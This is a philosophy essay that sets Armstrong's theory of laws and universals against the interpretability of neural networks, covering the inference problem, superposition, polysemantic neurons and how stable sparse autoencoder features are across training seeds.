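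Lewis had an answer to part of this worry. How simple a system is depends on the language we state it in. Someone could invent a predicate F that applied only to things in worlds where a certain complicated theory was true, and then state the whole theory as "everything is F". Lewis therefore required the basic predicates to stand for perfectly natural properties, the elite minority he used to explain resemblance. This requirement doesn't settle how to weigh simplicity against strength. A Humean can hope that one system is so far ahead that it would be best by any reasonable standard, but there is no guarantee that the world has such a system.

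The best-system account also seems to explain less than Armstrong's. If laws only summarise events, they cannot make the events happen. Beebee (2011), in *Necessary Connections and the Problem of Induction*, replies that most explanations of regularities do not mention necessary connections. A good explanation of why emus don't fly would describe the wings that a bird of that size and weight would need, and adding that emus *can't* fly would not help. Scientists usually explain a regularity by fitting it into a more general one or by describing a mechanism, and Humeans can do both. Armstrong's account has an advantage only for fundamental regularities, which do not follow from anything deeper. He can say that N is responsible for them, while a Humean has to accept them as brute facts.

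### Why should N necessitate anything?

Whether N explains these regularities depends on what N is. Van Fraassen raises two problems. The identification problem is to say which relation N is. The inference problem is to show that if N holds between F and G, then all Fs are Gs.

N(F,G) is a fact about two universals, but the conclusion is about the things that have them, so the inference needs an extra premise to connect the two. Van Fraassen compares universals to parents and their instances to children. If X knows Y, it does not follow that X's children are also Y's children.

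An easy solution to one problem tends to make the other harder. If N holds between F and G exactly when all Fs are Gs, the inference is immediate, but N also holds between being a gold sphere and being less than a mile wide, so that accidental regularity counts as a law. If N is some other relation, the theory can exclude accidents, but it must explain why that relation guarantees anything about Fs.

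Lewis thought that Armstrong's terminology hid the problem. Calling a relation "necessitation" makes it sound obvious that an F must be a G, but the relation deserves the name only if it does create that necessary connection. Lewis wrote that it cannot do so just by having the name, any more than one can "have mighty biceps just by being called 'Armstrong'".

Dretske compared laws of nature to a constitution. A constitution relates the offices of a government to one another, and these relations constrain whoever holds the offices. Relations between universals might likewise constrain the things that have those universals. Van Fraassen replies that a constitution has force because people continue to enforce it, whereas nothing comparable enforces a relation between universals.

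Armstrong tried to close the gap in 1983 by proposing that the law N(F,G) is itself a universal. Its instances are the cases in which something's being F necessitates its being G, so the regularity consists of the law's instances. According to van Fraassen, this shows at most that anything that is both F and G is G because of the law. It does not rule out an F that is not G, which a solution to the inference problem must do.

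Ten years later, in a reply to van Fraassen, Armstrong identified N with causation. We are familiar with causation between particular events, as when a spark causes a fire. He suggested that N is the same relation, holding between types of event. This is a reasonable answer to the identification problem, because it connects N to something familiar. It helps less with the inference problem. If one spark causes one fire, both must have occurred, but it doesn't follow that the next spark will cause a fire. Any guarantee that it will has to come from causation between types, which is the unfamiliar part of the proposal.

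Tooley instead defined N as a contingent relation between universals that cannot be analysed into facts about particulars, and whose holding between F and G entails that all Fs are Gs. Sider (1992), in *Tooley's Solution to the Inference Problem*, calls this a solution by stipulation. The definition specifies which relation Tooley means, if there is one, but does not explain how any relation could fit the description.

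Tooley later suggested that when it is a law that Fs are Gs, the universal F exists only as part of the conjunctive universal F-and-G, so nothing can have F without having both. Sider objects that having part of something does not generally involve having all of it. A piece of cake can be in someone's mouth without the whole cake being there. The inference would work if F were *identical* to F-and-G, but that leads to an absurd result. Suppose that in some world everything with unit negative charge has spin ½ by law, and vice versa. Each property would then be identical to the conjunction of the two, and so to the other.

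Supporting the inference with a second law, which says that all Fs are Gs when N(F,G) holds, leads to a regress. Van Fraassen points out that the second law would need a third to support it, and so on. An infinite series of laws is not contradictory, but each explanation depends on the next, so the regularity is never explained.

The philosopher Alexander Bird later developed a similar regress against Armstrong in particular. Armstrong rejects powers that belong to things over and above their other properties. If N makes Fs be Gs by its nature, then N seems to be an exception, and Armstrong needs to say why ordinary properties could not be exceptions too. If N does not do this by its nature, something else must connect N to the regularity, and the same choice arises for that further thing.

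Hildebrand prefers Jonathan Schaffer's reply. Every theory has some basic items, and we explain what they are partly by stating axioms about them. If it is an axiom that all Fs are Gs whenever N(F,G) holds, then anyone who accepts N(F,G) has already accepted the regularity. We can read the axiom as a description of N that is true only if something fits it, in reply to van Fraassen's warning that we can't make an argument valid by postulating that it is valid. Sider takes a similar attitude to Tooley's stipulation. He thinks the lack of a deeper account is disappointing but not fatal, because we can treat N as a theoretical posit, like the subatomic particles that physicists introduced to explain their data.

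This seems to me the best available reply to the inference problem,

 but it means that N has to earn its place as particles did. Theories that include particles make predictions that other theories do not. N(F,G) and the bare regularity agree about every F there will ever be. As van Fraassen observes, conforming cases alone therefore cannot favour the law over the regularity, so the case for N rests on its being a better explanation.

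### Exceptions and probabilities

Armstrong also wanted to allow for laws that do not entail that all Fs are Gs. Suppose that Fs are Gs unless they are also H. He could not say that being F-and-not-H necessitates being G, because he did not believe in negative universals. According to Beebee, he said instead that N(F,G) still holds but is an "oaken" law, whereas an "iron" law is one for which no interfering factor exists. Armstrong insisted that N is the same relation in both cases. If so, Schaffer's axiom needs qualifying, because N(F,G) guarantees only that Fs are Gs when nothing interferes, and we need further information to know when that is.

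Probabilistic laws raise a different difficulty. Armstrong treated such a law as a universal whose instances are the cases in which the probable outcome occurs, and on his view every universal must have an instance. Van Fraassen shows that this changes the probabilities. Suppose that each F has a ¾ chance of being G and that there are only two Fs. Normally there would be a 1/16 chance that neither was G, but the law would have no instances in that case, so Armstrong has to exclude it. The probabilities of the remaining outcomes must sum to 1, so each F's chance of being G rises from ¾ to ⅘. With *n* Fs, a chance of P becomes P/(1 − (1 − P)ⁿ).

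The difference is tiny when *n* is large, and a theorist who accepted uninstantiated universals could avoid it. But it is strange for one atom's chance of decaying to depend on how many other atoms there are.

### Hildebrand's circle

Hildebrand argues that even if N does necessitate, Armstrong cannot combine it with the rest of his metaphysics. The argument concerns what is prior to what, in the sense of helping to explain why it exists. Hildebrand compares this to the order in which God would have to create things. Nothing can be prior to itself, and if A is prior to B and B is prior to C, then A is prior to C. Armstrong seems committed to three claims about this order:

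1. States of affairs are prior to universals, because universals are abstractions from them.
2. Laws are prior to many states of affairs, because laws govern what happens.
3. Universals are prior to laws, because laws are relations between them. A chaotic world could contain universals without laws, but N(F,G) could not exist without F and G.

Together these claims form a circle. Universals help to explain laws, which help to explain states of affairs, which explain universals.

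A defender might deny that laws help to explain which universals exist. Perhaps every fundamental property already had instances at the beginning of the universe, and the laws have only produced new instances since then. Hildebrand replies that this would have to be true of every possible world with laws of this kind, not only of ours. But it seems possible for a law to produce the first instance of some property long after the beginning, and metaphysicians should not forbid physicists from proposing such a law.

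The defender could also say that the three claims involve different kinds of explanation, which do not combine into a circle. Hildebrand answers that we would still have no coherent account of what God could create first. This answer is persuasive if a metaphysical theory must give a single order of creation, but Hildebrand concedes that this assumption may look question-begging.

If the argument succeeds, the natural way to keep N is to drop the first claim and accept universals that are prior to their instances, which is the Platonism Armstrong wanted to avoid. Someone who shares his naturalism can instead accept a Humean account of laws, but then loses the explanation of regularities that made N attractive.

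### Does necessity justify induction?

A sceptic about induction wants a non-circular reason to think that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones. Armstrong claimed that no regularity theorist could escape this scepticism. He thought his own theory could do better, because it divides an inductive inference into two steps. We first infer N(F,G) as the best explanation of why all observed Fs have been Gs. We then deduce from N(F,G) that the unobserved Fs are Gs as well.

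A naive regularity theorist can't reason in this way, because on their view the law is only the fact that all Fs, observed and unobserved, are Gs. The unobserved cases don't explain why the observed Fs are Gs, which is what needed explaining.

Beebee accepts, for the sake of argument, that inference to the best explanation is rational and that necessary connections explain regularities. But there are two necessary connections we might infer:

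- **Timeless:** F and G are necessarily connected at all times.
- **So far:** F and G have been necessarily connected so far.

A timeless necessary connection and one that has held only so far would both explain why the observed Fs have been Gs, but only the timeless one implies anything about the next F. The timeless connection might be the best explanation of why *all* Fs, past and future, are Gs, but we do not yet know that they are, since induction was supposed to establish it. To infer that the connection is timeless from the fact that it has held so far, we would need another inductive inference, which is what the sceptic questions. Beebee discusses limits in time, but the argument also works for limits in place. If every F we have examined was in one region, a necessary connection that holds only in that region would explain what we have seen.

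Beebee answers the objection that a necessary connection can't have a time limit by describing several ways it could, most of them using Armstrong's own ideas. Since N(F,G) is contingent, N might relate F and G for a few billion years and then stop. If real necessity can't stop, there might be a similar relation that guarantees that Fs are Gs, but only until a certain date. Armstrong allowed for "cosmic epochs" with different laws, in which case N would relate being an F *in a particular epoch* to being G. Or N(F,G) might be an oaken law, which holds only if nothing interferes, and the passing of a certain date might be the interfering factor.

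A more promising objection is that the timeless connection is simpler. A connection that ends must end at some date, and any date seems arbitrary. Beebee replies that the "so far" hypothesis leaves open when, or whether, the connection will end. This doesn't make it a worse explanation. If you draw a red ball from a bag and ask why it was red, "all the balls are red" is a good answer even if it doesn't specify the shade of each ball.

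This reply is open to question, because the timeless hypothesis entails the "so far" hypothesis, so the two are not strictly rivals. It may be fairer to compare the timeless connection with connections that end on particular dates. The timeless connection is simpler than any of these. But there are indefinitely many possible end dates, so even if the timeless connection is more likely than each dated alternative, it need not be more likely than all of them together.

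The timeless hypothesis also makes predictions, which scientists usually count in a theory's favour. Beebee argues that Armstrong can't appeal to this against a sceptic, who doubts that we have any reason to believe predictions. The philosopher John Foster objected that a law with a time limit would be puzzling, because we would want to know what was special about the moment it ended. Beebee answers that we find change more puzzling than constancy because we expect the future to be like the past, and the sceptic is asking us to justify that expectation.

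Perhaps Armstrong needs only a weaker claim, that people who believe in timeless necessity have a reason to trust induction and Humeans do not. Beebee calls this a double standard. Humeans can believe in timeless *regularities*, which would give them just as good a reason, and neither side can justify its belief without induction.

We also don't need laws to make reasonable predictions. Dretske had argued that we can reach conclusions about unexamined cases only through a hypothesis that explains the examined ones, and he thought laws were especially suited to this. Van Fraassen gives a counterexample. Someone is about to show you ten coins, all from Peter's pocket or all from Paul's. You know that Peter had ten dimes and fifty nickels, and that Paul had sixty dimes. If the first seven coins are dimes, they probably came from Paul, so the other three are probably dimes too. This prediction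 is reasonable because you know what was in each pocket, even though no law of nature requires coins in Paul's pocket to be dimes.

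## What the instances of a feature have in common

Armstrong's reasons for rejecting "C-or-M" give two tests of the first premise, that all instances of a feature share something strictly identical. A universal has to be the same in each of its instances, and having it should affect what a thing can do. Armstrong never applied these tests to neural networks, and interpretability researchers do not use them, but we can easily try them on a well-known neuron that responds to both cats and cars.

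### A neuron for cats and cars

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The paper calls such neurons polysemantic because they respond to several unrelated things. To check whether the neuron was detecting some subtle likeness between cat faces and car fronts, the researchers used feature visualisation, which adjusts an image until the neuron responds as strongly as possible. The resulting images contained the eyes and whiskers of cats, furry legs and shiny car fronts, but nothing common to all of them.

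If we leave the legs aside, we can treat "cat face or car front" as a property of images. One photograph shows a cat's face and no car, and another shows a car and no cat. As with C-or-M, the fact that one description fits both photographs doesn't mean they have anything identical in common. The first activates the neuron because it contains eyes and whiskers, and its being cat-or-car adds nothing to that cause.

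A defender of disjunctive properties could reply that a disjunctive property is itself identical in all its instances, and that Armstrong merely assumes otherwise. Meinertsen (2020), in *Against Disjunctive Properties*, concedes that Armstrong offers no serious argument on this point, so the identity test needs support from the rest of Armstrong's system, such as the principle that whatever exists makes a difference to something's causal powers. Meinertsen prefers an argument from truthmakers. Whatever makes it true that a thing is F also makes it true that it is F or G, so we don't need a disjunctive property to account for the second truth.

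The neuron's own state is a better candidate for what the instances share. An active neuron passes a number to the next layer, which multiplies it by fixed weights. If the number is 4 and the weights to two later neurons are 0.5 and −1, the neuron adds 2 to the input of one and subtracts 4 from the input of the other, whether the image shows a cat or a car. The value gives the network's state the same power in both cases, as the causal test requires. The total effect will usually differ because the other neurons differ between the two images, but two objects with equal charge and unequal mass also differ in their total effects.

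The cat-or-car feature fails Armstrong's tests if it is a property of images, but it seems to pass his causal test if it is a state of the model.

The unity of the state is also weak evidence that the neuron represents one kind of thing. Elsewhere in InceptionV1, separate pathways detect left-facing and right-facing dog heads, and later neurons respond to either. "Left-facing or right-facing dog head" sounds disjunctive, but the two obviously have a lot in common. The philosopher Louise Antony, whom Meinertsen criticises, made a similar point with cows and bulls. "Cow or bull" looks disjunctive in English, but German speakers can use the single word "Kuh" for either. The dog-head neuron and the cat-and-car neuron both turn several kinds of evidence into one value, so we have to look at dogs, cats and cars to find out that only the dog-head neuron represents a unified kind of thing.

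### Degrees of activation

"Being active" covers a range of states, since the neuron's value might be 4 on one image and 1.3 on another. Philosophers call a general property such as colour or mass a determinable, and the specific properties under it, such as scarlet or a mass of two kilograms, its determinates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates* explains how this differs from a disjunction such as "red or round". Red and round need not be alike, and one thing can be both, whereas red and blue are alike in being colours, and nothing can be both all over. Strengths of activation are like colours in this respect, since they are all ways of being active and the neuron can have only one of them on a given image.

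If only determinates are universals, two activations strictly share a feature only when their values are equal, and "the feature is active" covers a large family of states. If the determinable is also a universal, all the active cases share it. Armstrong rejected determinables in 1987, accepted some in 1997 and rejected them again in 2010. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Determinables and Determinates* says he accepted those in functional laws, which relate one quantity to another. A neuron would fit that exception because its effect on a later neuron is always its value multiplied by a weight.

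For directions, however, the determinable includes too much. Every activation has some score along every direction, and in the earlier example even the English word scored 0.2 for French. Having a score is therefore something the French activations share with the English ones. A researcher could count only scores above 3, but would then be choosing which determinates to group together.

Sometimes the cut-off between active and inactive is part of how the network works. Many networks apply a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so a neuron whose inputs sum to a negative number has no effect on the next layer. A direction that does not correspond to a single neuron has no such cut-off unless a later layer applies one.

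### Three features in two dimensions

Another complication is that a network can represent more features than its activations have dimensions. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads the information about cars over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, instead of keeping a pure car detector. Olah and colleagues called this superposition, and suggested that it lets the network use fewer neurons with little loss as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

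Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate the geometry with three colours in a plane:

- Red is (1, 0).
- Green is (−1/2, √3/2).
- Blue is (−1/2, −√3/2).

Each direction is 120 degrees from the other two, which is as far apart as three directions in a plane can be. To represent a mixture of red, green and blue, we multiply each colour's direction by the amount of that colour and add the results. To read an amount back, we score the sum along that colour's direction. Any two of the directions have a score of −1/2, so the reading for red is the amount of red minus half the total amount of green and blue.

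| Colours present | Activation | Red reading | Green reading | Blue reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Red 1, green 1 | (1/2, √3/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Red 1, green 0.2 | (0.9, 0.17) | 0.9 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
| Red 1/3 | (1/3, 0) | 1/3 | −1/6 | −1/6 |
| Red 1, green 2/3, blue 2/3 | (1/3, 0) | 1/3 | −1/6 | −1/6 |

When only red is present, the other readings are negative, and ReLU sets them to zero. When red and green are both present, each reads at half strength. A small amount of green beside a lot of red reads as zero. The dark red and salmon pink in the last two rows produce the same activation, so no later layer could distinguish them. If at most two of the three colours are ever present, no two mixtures share an activation.

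Networks can learn such arrangements. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually all present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposite pairs. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, as a pentagon.

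In real models the overlaps can be much smaller. Among *n* directions in *d* dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by at least √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))). This minimum is 1/2 for three directions in a plane, but only about 0.03 for 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, if the directions are suitably spread, a simple readout can identify every combination of up to roughly √d active features, and nearly all random combinations of up to roughly d/log n.

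Superposition often produces polysemantic neurons, but neurons can be polysemantic without it. For example, two features in two dimensions, each at 45 degrees to the neurons, would make both neurons polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons seem to be common in language models. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a finding by Geva and colleagues that neurons in a small language model responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average.

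In the colour example, which bears on the first premise, "the red feature" could mean either the amount of red that went in or the value read from the activation. The amount can't be recovered from the activation alone, because dark red and salmon have different amounts of red but identical activations. The reading is in the activation, but it falls from 1 to 1/2 when green is added to the same amount of red. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats a stored feature as useful to the extent that its value can be read back, which is a matter of degree, unlike strict identity.

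### Four definitions

Elhage and colleagues found it hard to define "feature". Counting any function of the input would include mixtures such as cat-plus-car. Counting only properties that people understand would exclude any chemical structure that a protein-folding model discovered before chemists did. Their preferred definition is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this definition is slightly circular. It also makes the features of a small network depend on what a larger one would do, which is not something two of the small network's activations could share.

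Four other definitions are in wide use, and they divide the examples differently.

| A feature is | The cat-and-car neuron | The three colours |
|---|---|---|
| A computational primitive, or basic variable of the network's algorithm | One variable, or two if the network is imitating a larger one | Two coordinates, or three colours |
| A direction | One feature among endlessly many | Three features among endlessly many |
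| An element of a learned dictionary | One element or several, depending on the dictionary | Two elements or three |
| A unit of intervention | One unit, since switching it off affects cats and cars together | Three units that interfere with one another |

The idea of a computational primitive comes closest to what a realist wants, but it assumes that we know which algorithm the network runs. Suppose a network sorts pictures of red and blue eggs and cubes. We could describe it as using two variables, colour and shape, or four, one for each kind of object. Both descriptions can match its behaviour on every picture tested so far.

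Defining a feature as a direction avoids this problem because any direction counts. Joshi and colleagues go further and define a feature as any subspace of the model's representations, of one or more dimensions, and treat its meaning as a separate empirical question. On this definition the cat-and-car neuron is a feature and its instances share a score, but so do the instances of a direction chosen at random.

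Interventions help rule out candidate features, since changing a random direction may do nothing interesting. But superposition makes interventions imprecise, because ablating one feature can weaken another even when the first is absent. Suppose that only green is present and a researcher ablates red. The activation (−1/2, √3/2) has a score of −1/2 along the red direction, so removing that component leaves (0, √3/2), and the reading for green falls from 1 to 3/4.

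### Are features the basic units?

Olah and colleagues proposed that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, and compared them to cells in biology. Much of their evidence came from neurons that detect curves. As the researchers rotated an image of a curve, one neuron gradually stopped responding and the neuron for the next orientation began to respond. They also read a method for detecting curves from the network's weights. When they set new weights by hand to carry out that method, the result closely imitated the original neurons.

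There is also a theoretical reason to expect features to be directions. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, so it can pick out a direction in one step, while more complicated arrangements generally take several steps.

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, add that features unify inputs that look very different. Their main example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic researchers found in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to the bridge's name, to descriptions such as "the coloured bridge in SF", to mentions of the bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. Only the bridge produced the feature's strongest activations. When the researchers increased the feature's strength, the model brought every conversation back to the bridge, even when asked about the food at McDonald's.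 It is reasonable to think that these inputs led to a common state that affected what the model wrote.

The strong feature hypothesis extends this picture to all of a network's computation. Smith accepts that many directions have understandable meanings but objects to this stronger claim on several grounds. It is unclear which concepts are simple enough to have their own direction, since "dog" might be one concept or a collection of breeds. A network that represents three colours and three shapes needs only six directions, but a large enough SAE could learn nine, one for each combination, which would not show that the network represents colour and shape separately. Some internal states may also have no meaning in terms of the input or output, like the variable a program uses to count its steps.

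Smith's deepest objection draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can know something without explicitly representing it. A chess program might prefer one move because a long search favoured it, without any internal state that represents the reason. If we say that a model recognises Arabic because it has an Arabic feature, we still have to explain how the feature recognises Arabic. Smith later wrote that the critique should have been more confident and called the hypothesis wrong.

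I find these objections convincing against the strong hypothesis. They mostly don't affect the first premise, which is about what the instances of a feature have in common if the feature exists. But they limit how widely that premise applies, because knowledge that a model has only tacitly may have no instances to compare.

### Coffee and coffins

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested how well results like those for the Golden Gate Bridge feature hold up in another model. They used Llama 3.1 8B and existing SAEs, each with about 32,000 latents, for all 32 of its layers. Another language model had labelled each latent after seeing text that activated it.

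The basic results held up. A latent in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and more strongly when a sentence was more closely about coffee. Without intervention, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but it answered coffee when the researchers strengthened the latent.

Other latents did not match their labels. One in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee", responded to the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers suppressed it and asked the model to complete a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A latent for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" responded to words that followed "cup of" or "drank", so it was active on "cup of poison" but not on "coffee" by itself.

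Layer 18 had five latents with coffee-related labels. The researchers wrote ten words or phrases to suit each label and compared the latents' rescaled responses to them. If the labels described real differences, each latent should have responded most strongly to its own list, but only one of the five did.

Steering was also unpredictable. Strengthening a tennis latent a little made the model name soccer as its favourite sport, and strengthening it further changed the answer to tennis. Strengthening a latent about coffee and health first changed the model's favourite drink to coffee and then, at higher strengths, to tea.

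Ronge and colleagues chose examples by hand and say that they lacked the resources for a representative sample, so we can't infer from their study how common these failures are. Their examples do show that casual inspection can miss a wrong label. The instances of the "coff" latent share a string of letters rather than the property given in the label. It is hard to say what distinguishes the five overlapping latents from one another, or whether "the coffee feature" refers to any one of them. Whether another SAE would have divided coffee in the same way is a separate question.

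### Must universals be physical?

Someone who shares Armstrong's physicalism could accept the whole case for features and still deny that they are universals. Physical theories include mass and charge but not scores along a direction. An activation is a physical arrangement in a computer, so at best a feature is a structural property of the hardware, like P-R-Q, which things share only if their parts match. But a computer can hold the number 4 as stored charge in one component and as the settings of some switches in another, so two activations that are equal in every way that matters to the network may share no relevant structural universal. This can happen even within a single model.

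A realist could accept this and say that features are real without being universals. As Meinertsen explains, Armstrong recognised "second-class" properties, which depend entirely on the universals and add nothing to what exists. He called them an "ontological free lunch". Armstrong would probably have counted features among them. Features would then be real, but the realist would have to give up the first premise, because second-class properties need not be strictly identical in their instances.

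Another reply is to keep universals but drop the restriction to physics, as Armstrong's theory permits. Williams and colleagues hold that no level of explanation is more real than the others. If so, having the value 4 could be a universal of computation even though the hardware varies. But they also say the best level to study depends largely on the researcher's goals, whereas Armstrong wanted universals to be independent of anyone's goals.

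The realist might instead identify the feature with its role, so that its instances share the property of being in *some* physical state that functions as a 4 in the next layer's computation. This fits how engineers think about networks, but the property looks like a long disjunction of physical states, which is the kind Armstrong's identity test was meant to exclude. A nominalist can describe the same facts by saying that the states have the same effects on later layers. Ablation and steering experiments measure those effects, and their results would be the same whichever description is right.

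## Found in the model or made by the method

The second premise of the argument about features is that what a feature's instances share exists regardless of the method researchers use to look for it. The five overlapping coffee latents in Llama 3.1 8B give some reason to doubt this, since a different SAE might have divided coffee differently. If so, part of what researchers report comes from their method.

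A pattern is an artefact if the method would have produced it even if the model had learned nothing that corresponds to it. Researchers can test for this in two ways. They can apply a different method to the same model, in which case any change in the results is due to the method. Or they can keep the method and change the model, for example by replacing its trained weights with random numbers. If a pattern turns up just as often in the random network, it is not evidence that the trained network learned anything.

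Artefacts have at least three sources. A method may start from random numbers that affect its result. It may have built-in assumptions, such as that every activation is a sum of a few directions. Or it may be flexible enough to find almost any pattern in almost any network.

### Starting from different random numbers

An SAE starts with random weights, which are determined by a number called the seed, and training adjusts them a little at a time. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data from the same model in the same order, changing only the seed.

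The latents in an SAE have no natural order, so latent 500 in one might correspond to latent 9,000 in another. Paulo and Belrose therefore used an algorithm that pairs off the latents of two SAEs to make the average similarity as high as possible. They measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. Each latent has one direction for detecting its pattern and another for rebuilding the activation, and the latents were matched once by each. A latent counted as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. That allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees, which is much closer than chance would usually produce, because two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to right angles.

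Only 30% of latents were shared between SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for smaller SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, a small research model. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the latent paired with it in another SAE responded to fragments of words. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but not a list of the features the model truly uses.

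Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and recorded how often each latent reappeared (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, June 2026). About half the latents were stable, meaning that a similar latent turned up in at least 95% of the other SAEs. About a tenth were unstable, with a similar latent in at most 5%.

The researchers then compared the effects of removing stable and unstable latents, removing four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents are active less often. Removing the stable latents still did far more damage, both to the reconstruction of the activations and to GPT-2's predictions. The unstable latents tended to respond to punctuation and pieces of words, and GPT-5 could usually distinguish the two groups using only written descriptions of the latents. In GPT-2, at least, the differences between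 SAEs trained with different seeds were mostly in latents that had little effect on the model. More training helped only up to a point, and around 8% of latents were still unstable after ten billion tokens.

### One plane, different axes

An unstable latent may be a different description of something that every SAE has found. Suppose that two SAEs each use two latents to cover the same plane:

- The first SAE has **a** = (1, 0) and **b** = (0, 1).
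- The second SAE has **c** = (0.6, 0.8) and **d** = (−0.8, 0.6).

The activation (1, 2) is 1**a** + 2**b**, but it is also 2.2**c** + 0.4**d**. Both SAEs reconstruct it perfectly, and could do the same for any other point in the plane if they could use negative amounts. (Real SAEs can't, so they need more latents to cover a plane, but the same problem arises.) But **a** has no counterpart in the second SAE by the 0.7 standard, because its similarity to **c** is 0.6 and **d** points mostly the other way. The two SAEs describe the same plane using different axes, like two maps of one town with grids at different angles.

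SAEs are trained to use few latents, and this is supposed to determine which axes are right. The activation (0, 2) needs only **b** in the first SAE, but it needs 1.6**c** + 1.2**d** in the second. If most activations lie along **a** or **b**, the first SAE is better. If they are spread evenly around the plane, neither pair of axes is better, and which pair an SAE learns depends on its random start.

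Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed that this can happen by making artificial activations from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space, 20 of which lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds almost always recovered the 80 directions outside the plane. They also broadly recovered the plane itself, but their latents for it reappeared across seeds only about a quarter of the time.

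The evidence that the same thing happens in GPT-2 is good but less clear-cut. A classifier trained to recognise one SAE's unstable latents by their directions did nearly as well on another SAE, so unstable latents seem to come from the same region each time. But the region is large, with an effective dimension about 60% of that of the whole activation space, and two regions of that size would overlap a good deal by chance. The researchers say they have not shown that every unstable latent arises in this way.

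If the explanation is right, it supports only part of the second premise. The plane or larger subspace, and an activation's position within it, would be the same whichever seed researchers use. A claim about one direction in that subspace, such as "this is the French direction", may still depend on the seed.

More data can't always help either. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues proved that SAEs trained on smaller and larger samples converge on the same latents as the samples grow, given four conditions. One is that all the best possible SAEs have the same latents, apart from their order. The evenly spread plane violates this condition because many pairs of axes are equally good.

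Using Gemma 2 2B, they compared SAEs trained on up to 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. The table gives the percentage of latents in each smaller-data SAE that matched the reference by Paulo and Belrose's criterion. The standard SAE penalises total activity, while BatchTopK keeps only a set number of the strongest latents across each batch of activations.

| Training tokens | BatchTopK SAE | Standard SAE |
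|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

By 25 million tokens, these SAEs already reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations accurately before its individual latents have stabilised.

Even these percentages may be too high. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the latent has the same number in both SAEs. That would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights, so they probably shared a seed. Paulo and Belrose point out a similar problem with Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google DeepMind. Other researchers had matched latents between neighbouring layers, but DeepMind had used one seed for the whole collection, which probably explains some of the agreement.

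### What the design of an SAE puts in

An SAE depends on its seed, but also on how many latents its designers give it and how they keep most of them inactive. Many researchers hoped that, with the right choices, SAEs would find what *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* calls canonical units. A set of canonical units would be unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit could be broken down further.

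To test for completeness, the researchers moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the smaller SAE's reconstructions improved, the new latent must have carried information the smaller SAE lacked. If they got worse, the latent duplicated something the smaller SAE already had. In a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 latents, including one for the phrase "make sure", had no close counterpart in an SAE half the size. Small SAEs therefore miss things, but this doesn't count against the second premise, because a method can miss features that are real.

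One test of whether latents are atomic used a "meta-SAE", which breaks down the latents of another SAE the way an ordinary SAE breaks down activations. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and a few other things. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

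The meta-SAE could produce artefacts too, however, because it rests on the same assumptions as any SAE and approximates whatever it receives as a sum of a few parts. Some of the parts are odd. Those of the Einstein latent included one for words starting with a capital E, and those of a latent for the Android operating system included one for Californian cities.

On Armstrong's theory, the Einstein latent could be composite and still be real, because he accepted conjunctions such as C-and-M as universals. The important question is why the SAE treats the combination as a unit. In Smith's example of colours and shapes, a large SAE learns a latent for each combination because one active latent incurs a smaller penalty than two. A latent for "blue square" then responds to activations that really are in both the blue state and the square state, but it gives the false impression that the model handles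 blue squares as a unit.

Researchers can measure how an SAE's design affects which directions it recovers by training it on data whose underlying directions they already know. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, created artificial activations by adding together about 20 directions at a time from a set of 3,200. They then trained four types of SAE, each with exactly 3,200 latents and the right level of sparsity. When every direction was equally common, a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of latents active for each input, recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types recovered almost none (BatchTopK found three), even though their reconstructions accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in the activations.

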